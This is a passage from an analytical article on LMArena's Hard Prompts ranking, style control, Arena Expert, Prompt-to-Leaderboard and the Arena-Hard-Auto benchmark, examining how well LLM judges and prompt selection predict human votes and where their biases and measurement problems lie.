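Length mattered far more than formatting, with a coefficient of 0.249 against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS normalised by the standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of the time between equal models. That is equivalent to a 43-point lead on the leaderboard, more than the gap between first and fifteenth place today.

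Limiting the ranking to hard prompts did not remove this effect:

| Model | Overall rank, before and after style control | Hard-prompt rank, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

GPT-4o-mini ranked higher on hard prompts than overall before the adjustment. Voters liked its style at least as much when the question was technical. It placed fourth in the Hard Prompts ranking in August 2024, so the category did not reliably screen out pleasing but shallow answers.

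Style control can also overcorrect. LMSYS warned that its analysis is observational, and that length and quality may have a common cause. An answer that works through a problem step by step is longer and more likely to be right, so removing the effect of length may also remove credit for a better answer. This is a bigger concern for hard prompts than for small talk, since the user in the Gaussian integral example explicitly asked for steps and a detailed explanation. Randomised trials that varied only the presentation would measure its effect, and LMSYS said it hoped to run some.

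The adjustment has since become routine. In its August 2025 changelog, Arena presented the plain Bradley-Terry fit on its search leaderboard as an exception, which implies that style control was by then the default for ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena applied the same kind of adjustment to battles that begin as one-model chats. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and the model whose maker had produced the earlier part of the conversation. These battles contain more hard prompts than usual, so an uncorrected bias would have affected the Hard Prompts ranking most.

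### Tuning models for the vote

If voters have predictable tastes, developers can train for them. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that differed from the one it released. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's battles, added the released version to the leaderboard and tightened its policies. In an interview that Willison also quoted, Mark Zuckerberg said the released version ranked lower because it had no such tuning. It is now 260th overall and 255th on hard prompts.

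Filtering the prompts does little to protect against this, because the same people vote on the hard prompts. A developer who trained a model to please these voters would expect gains in both the overall and hard-prompt rankings, and style control would remove only the gains that come from length and formatting.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised a separate problem in *The Leaderboard Illusion*: some developers tested several variants in private and disclosed only the results they liked. This inflates scores even if nobody tunes a model for the Arena. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants, and each score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 8 points. The highest-scoring variant's score will be about 6 points too high on average, by luck alone. The votes that raised it by chance include votes on hard prompts, so its hard-prompt score will be too high by about the same amount.

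New votes remove the effect of this kind of luck. Since September 2025, the site has marked the score of a model it first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model receives enough votes after its public release. That month, the site also began discarding votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

### Arena Expert

By late 2025 about a third of all prompts counted as hard, and many of them were not very demanding. LMArena's own examples include how to get rid of algae in an aquarium and how to compute two dates in Python. Arena Expert, which LMArena launched on 5 November 2025, is much narrower and includes only 5.5% of prompts. The language model DeepSeek-V3-0324 judges whether each prompt probably reflects the reasoning and framing of an expert in the field.

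LMArena found that 3.8% of all prompts are labelled both expert and hard, so about 30% of expert prompts are not hard by the seven criteria. Most of these are advanced but non-technical, such as a request to analyse the miscommunication behind a railway incident. Another is a problem in probability theory about infinite paths through a random tree, to be answered to ten decimal places. By any ordinary standard, this is harder than the aquarium question. It presumably failed the criteria for creativity and real-world application, and failing two criteria is enough to exclude a prompt. The expert label avoids this flaw, but it is harder to inspect because it is a single overall judgement.

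In LMArena's equal-sized samples, the top 30 models spanned 84 points on expert prompts, compared with 66 on hard prompts. The wider spread again comes with less precise scores. At launch, Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 1,501 points, give or take 26, and its interval overlapped with that of the ninth-place model, which scored 45 points lower.

The effect on individual models can be large. On 1 December 2025, with style control on, LMArena had Claude Opus 4.5 at 1,460 and xAI's Grok 4.1 at 1,465 in its general ranking. On expert prompts the scores were 1,545 and 1,440. The formula for expected win rates turns these into

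$$\frac{1}{1+10^{5/400}} \approx 0.49 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{1+10^{-105/400}} \approx 0.65$$

so Opus goes from a coin flip to winning nearly two battles in three. Some of that may be luck. Opus 4.5 had joined the leaderboard only five days earlier, and the version of it that reasons before answering gained 52 points on expert prompts instead of 85. But the direction has held up. In November 2026 Opus 4.5 is 15 places above Grok 4.1 overall and 44 places above it on hard prompts, a ranking with far more votes behind it.

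### A ranking for each prompt

Any category groups prompts that have little in common. A prompt about a server configuration and one about a hydroponic solution are both hard, but a model that is good at one may be mediocre at the other. Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a 2025 method, predicts a separate ranking for each prompt instead of using categories.

To rank models on a single prompt, the method trains a language model on past battles to predict each competitor's Bradley-Terry strength from the prompt. Counting votes can't produce this ranking, because users almost never put the same prompt to more than one pair of models. In the formula for the expected win rate, the fixed scores $R_A$ and $R_B$ become functions $R_A(x)$ and $R_B(x)$ of the prompt $x$. Training combines evidence from similar prompts, so votes on old questions about tomatoes can help estimate the strengths for a new one about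 lettuce. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* page describes a public dataset for the task with 128,287 comparisons among 53 models.

This removes the cut-off at six criteria and the labelling errors that matter so much near it. It still relies on voters, so it would learn to favour long answers as readily as correct ones. It also gives a language model a larger role than the labeller has. A wrong label only puts a real vote in the wrong category, whereas here the ranking itself is a prediction, and nobody can check it against votes on that one prompt. Arena uses the general idea in Max, released in February (Arena, 2026), which sends each user's prompt to the model that is predicted to handle it best.

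## Arena-Hard-Auto, the automatic benchmark built on the same criteria

The Hard Prompts category is a ranking that changes as people vote. Arena-Hard-Auto is a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts that meet the same criteria, with a language model judge comparing the answers in place of voters. Developers can run it on a model that no user has tried yet. Hugging Face's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page recommends it to anyone curious how a model might perform on Chatbot Arena, so the main test of the benchmark is how well it predicts votes.

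### From 200,000 prompts to 500

Li and colleagues describe their selection method, BenchBuilder, in the Arena-Hard paper. They started with 200,000 Arena prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations, and non-English prompts. An embedding model turned each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings had similar lists. A clustering algorithm then used these lists to sort the prompts into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo gave each prompt a hardness score, which cost about $500 in total.

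Li and colleagues discarded every prompt that scored below 6 and every topic with an average score below 5. The second rule removed topics such as greetings, which averaged 2.7, along with any demanding prompt that had been placed in them by accident. From the more than 500 topics that remained, they picked 250 at random and took two prompts from each.

Arena-Hard-Auto gives rare topics as much weight as popular ones, while the Hard Prompts category weights each topic by its number of votes. The two therefore test models on different mixes of prompts, even though they share a definition of "hard".

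The dataset on Hugging Face includes requests for a proof that $\mathbb{Q}(\sqrt{-11})$ is a principal ideal domain and for a chord progression in C major that sounds "sad and slow". The topic labels are rough. For example, the Android programming question "How to add toolbar in a fragment?" is under tips for managing PDFs.

### How the judge grades

The judge, GPT-4-Turbo by default, compares each of a model's 500 answers with the answer from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-0314. It is instructed to write its own answer first, then look for mistakes in the two answers and consider how helpful, relevant and concise they are. It ends with one of five verdicts: a tie, or either answer being slightly or significantly better. It judges every pair in both orders because judges can favour an answer for its position. That makes 1,000 judgements per model, which cost about $20.

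A strong preference counts as three wins, a slight one as one win, and a tie as half a win for each side. A model with 200 strong wins, 300 slight wins, 100 ties, 300 slight losses and 100 strong losses has 600 + 300 + 50 = 950 weighted wins and 300 + 300 + 50 = 650 weighted losses, so it scores 950/1,600, or about 59%. Without the weights, it would score 55%. The baseline scores exactly 50% by construction.

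The paper's appendix prints one judgement in full. The prompt asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, which writes music as letters and numbers. The judge writes its own tune, finds no significant mistakes in either answer, and rates GPT-4's tune slightly above GPT-3.5-Turbo's because its form is more traditional. But both tunes are wrongly marked as having four beats to the bar, when GPT-4's bars hold two and GPT-3.5-Turbo's hold three.

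### Two measures of a benchmark

Li and colleagues wanted a benchmark that tells models apart with confidence and puts them in the same order as voters do. They measured the first with separability, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap, and the second with confidence agreement. Here is an invented example with three models:

| Model | Interval on the benchmark | Interval on the Arena |
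|---|---|---|
| X | 60–64 | 1,240–1,250 |
| Y | 51–55 | 1,200–1,210 |
| Z | 49–53 | 1,215–1,225 |

The benchmark separates X from Y and X from Z, but the intervals of Y and Z overlap, so its separability is 2/3. For confidence agreement, a pair scores 1 if both rankings confidently put the same model ahead, −1 if they confidently disagree, and 0 if the benchmark can't separate the pair. The three pairs score 1, 1 and 0, averaging 0.67. With narrower intervals, the benchmark might confidently put Y above Z, while voters confidently put Z above Y. Separability would then rise to 100%, but confidence agreement would fall to 0.33.

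The paper's reported agreement of 90.9% fits the definition that LMSYS gave when it launched the benchmark, which leaves out pairs that the Arena can't separate. It doesn't fit the paper's own definition, which averages over all pairs and also scores a pair 0 if the Arena can't separate it. Under that definition, agreement could not have exceeded 85.8%, the share of pairs that the Arena ranking separated.

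### How well it matches the votes

The main test used 20 leading models from April 2024, which form 190 pairs. Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of the pairs, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench. AlpacaEval 2.0, another benchmark with a language model as judge, separated 83.2%, only eight pairs fewer than Arena-Hard-Auto.

MT-Bench shows why Li and colleagues wanted new measures. Its Spearman correlation, which compares the models' positions in two rankings, was 89.9% with the Arena, not far below Arena-Hard-Auto's 93.2%. But its confidence agreement was only 26.6%. Although MT-Bench ranked the models in roughly the same order as the Arena, its confidence intervals were too wide to rank most pairs reliably.

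Arena-Hard-Auto matched the Hard Prompts ranking better than the overall one:

| Human ranking used for comparison | Style control | Confidence agreement | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All English prompts | none | 90.9% | 93.2% | 80.0% |
| English Hard Prompts | none | 98.6% | 96.7% | 87.4% |
| English Hard Prompts | on the votes only | 94.4% | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| English Hard Prompts | on the votes and the judge | 98.6% | 98.6% | 93.7% |

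The 98.6% correlation reported in the paper's abstract applies only to the comparison with style control on both sides, where the confidence agreement is also 98.6%. Without style control, the confidence agreement is still 98.6%, but the correlation is 96.7%.

The rise from 90.9% to 98.6% also overstates the improvement, because the Hard Prompts ranking separates fewer pairs. The pairs that drop out are the close ones, which a benchmark is most likely to get wrong. Kendall's correlation, which covers all 190 pairs, shows a smaller gain. The benchmark reversed about 19 pairs relative to the overall English ranking and about 12 relative to the Hard Prompts ranking.

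These 20 models also differed widely in strength, from 82.6% for the best GPT-4-Turbo to 8.6% for Vicuna 33B, which makes them easier to rank than closely matched models. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) tried the benchmark's judging method on 20 stronger and more closely matched models, with Gemini 3.1 Flash as the judge. The Spearman correlation with human votes was 75%, with a confidence interval from 41% to 93%. They used only 100 randomly drawn prompts, so this is not a test of Arena-Hard-Auto itself, but it suggests that the 2024 figures may not hold for today's leading models.

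### Whether the selection helps

If the judge predicts votes well on any prompts, the seven criteria add nothing. Li and colleagues checked this by comparing their selected prompts with random ones, both from the Arena and from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT:

| Prompts | Confidence agreement | Separability | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 84.2% | 80.5% | 94.7% |
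| Random Arena prompts, first sample | 57.5% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| Random Arena prompts, second sample | 66.1% | 76.3% | 72.5% |
| Selected from WildChat | 88.6% | 86.7% | 91.5% |
| Random WildChat prompts | 36.4% | 75.6% | 45.5% |

Arena-Hard-Auto's agreement is lower here than in the main test, perhaps because the judge saw each Arena pair in only one order.

Selecting prompts clearly helps, mostly by bringing the judge's ordering of models closer to the voters'. On random Arena prompts, the judge separated nearly as many pairs of models as on the selected ones, but its ordering contradicted the votes more often. This seems odd because a random sample should resemble the prompts people vote on more closely than a technical selection does. One possible explanation is that votes on casual prompts depend on tastes that the judge's verdicts don't reflect, while the judge and the voters apply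 similar criteria to technical prompts.

The selected prompts also cover topics more evenly than the random ones, and the tests don't show how much of the gain comes from the more even coverage. The choice of labeller seems to matter little. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct selected the prompts, agreement on ten of the models was 86.0%, compared with 55.8% and 58.1% for random samples.

### What the agreement proves

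High agreement between Arena-Hard-Auto and the Hard Prompts ranking shows that a judge can predict how people vote on prompts of this kind, but not that the prompts are hard, because the benchmark and the category select them by the same criteria. If the criteria favoured easy technical questions, both would contain them and their rankings could still agree.

It also can't show that the votes are correct. A judge and a voter agree when both accept the same plausible wrong answer, such as those Tan and colleagues tested. Many voters would also miss the mistake that the judge missed in the folk tunes.

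The style-controlled comparison rules out the explanation that the judge matched the voters mainly because both prefer long, heavily formatted answers. If that were true, removing the effect of style from both sides should have lowered the correlation, but it rose from 96.7% to 98.6%. The comparison doesn't rule out other shared biases, such as a preference for a confident tone.

### Judges' biases

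A judge may favour models from its own family. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, Claude 3 Opus's score rose from 60.4% to 71.8%, and the two smaller Claude 3 models gained about 15 points each. But Yi-34B, an unrelated open model, gained 23.5 points, so much of the change probably comes from Claude's milder grading, as it tended not to rate any answer significantly better.

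As a remedy, Li and colleagues combine two judges, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With GPT-4-Turbo alone, OpenAI's models ranked on average 0.6 places higher than in the human ranking, and Anthropic's ranked 0.8 places lower. With both judges, OpenAI's ranked 0.4 places lower and Anthropic's 0.4 higher. These are small shifts among nine models. The comparison also leaves out Google's models, which a Gemini judge would be expected to favour.

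Judges also give detailed answers higher scores. When Li and colleagues instructed Llama-3.1-70B to explain things as thoroughly as possible, its score rose from 44.5% to 53.5%. With style control, the same instruction lowered its score slightly, from 41.7% to 39.8%. They concluded that the style-controlled scores can't be gamed through length or formatting.

The results support this, but the adjustment can also lower a model's score for formatting that gave it no advantage. Telling Llama to use as much formatting as possible hardly changed its ordinary score (44.9%), but its style-controlled score fell to 34.9%.

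### Whether judges follow their instructions

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) raised the more basic objection that the judge's verdict may have little to do with the standards it was told to apply. They gave four judges a new instruction to grade answers to Arena-Hard-Auto's prompts on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. These five criteria describe good answers and are unrelated to the seven that select prompts. The judges compared the answers on each criterion and then gave an overall verdict.

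Feuer and colleagues then tested how well the five scores explain the verdict by fitting

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict in judgement $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight of that criterion. The remainder $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the criteria don't explain. They also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, which helped only a little.

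| Judge | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B | 52–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

Most of the criteria correlated with one another above 0.93, so the judges barely distinguished, for example, correctness from completeness. Feuer and colleagues argued that the final ranking hides these problems because it turns messy verdicts into a smooth list of scores.

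The findings are a serious warning about weak judges, but they are less informative about Arena-Hard-Auto as its makers run it, because the study tested neither the default judge nor the original instruction, which doesn't ask for separate scores. The worst result also comes from a judge that failed to produce usable scores in more than 13% of cases, and those cases counted as ties.

Unexplained variation isn't necessarily random, either. Under the new instruction, judges were to decide how much each criterion should matter for each task. A judge that followed it would give correctness more weight for a proof than for a poem, and a formula with one fixed set of weights would leave part of that difference unexplained. Correlations would also be high if better models gave answers that were better in most respects.

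The benchmark's makers don't appear to have published a reply. Their best defense is the ranking's agreement with human votes, since a ranking made mostly of noise could not match the voters' order so closely. That would defend the ranking, but not the claim that judges apply the criteria they are given.

### Version 2

LMArena's *arena-hard-viewer*, a tool for browsing the benchmark's data, has included version 2 since about spring 2025. It replaces the prompts, the baseline and the judge:

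| | Version 0.1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 500 | 500 hard prompts and 250 for creative writing |
| Baseline | GPT-4-0314 | o3-mini for hard prompts, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing |
| Judge | GPT-4-Turbo | Gemini 2.5 for the official ranking, GPT-4.1 as an alternative |

The official ranking now uses style control. The creative writing prompts partly offset the technical slant of the seven criteria, but the hard prompts have become narrower, with 253 on coding, 247 on mathematics, and none like the sad chord progression prompt.

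A model can rank quite differently on the two parts. In the scores that *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) lists, o3-mini at its high reasoning setting is fifth on hard prompts and 18th on creative writing, while Gemini 2.5 Flash is tenth on both.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) tested how repeatable version 2's verdicts are. GPT-4.1 compared GPT-4.1 mini's and o3-mini's answers to the 500 hard prompts three times, with the same answers and instructions each time and the randomness setting at zero. The verdict (win, loss or tie) differed between any two runs on an average of 21.2% of prompts. GPT-4.1 mini's overall score still stayed between 52.8% and 54.0%, because the changes mostly cancelled out.

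Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength, which makes close calls unusually common, so the rate would probably be lower for most pairs. The result also partly answers Feuer and colleagues' concern, because random errors in single verdicts have little effect on an average over 500 prompts, although averaging can't remove a consistent bias. Small changes in score can still alter a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Under the benchmark's own scoring, the three runs placed GPT-4.1 mini 11th, 7th and 11th out of 28 models.

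Researchers have mostly used version 2 to check whether a new training method improves open-ended answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) used it to test models trained to give more varied answers, and *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) used it as a stand-in for human preference. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* used it on models trained with feedback from judges. This last use needs particular care, because a model trained to score well with one judge may have learned what judges in general score highly.

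LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* page lists a 98.6% correlation with human rankings for version 2, but that figure comes from the 2024 tests, which used the old prompts and the old judge.

The stronger baseline also makes version 2 a poor choice for small models. Lushtaku and colleagues ran both versions on eight open models with Gemma 4 31B as the judge. Qwen3.5-9B, the best of them, scored 81% on version 0.1 and 50% on version 2. The five weakest scored from 1% to 24% on version 0.1, but all scored 4% or less on version 2, which makes them almost impossible to tell apart.
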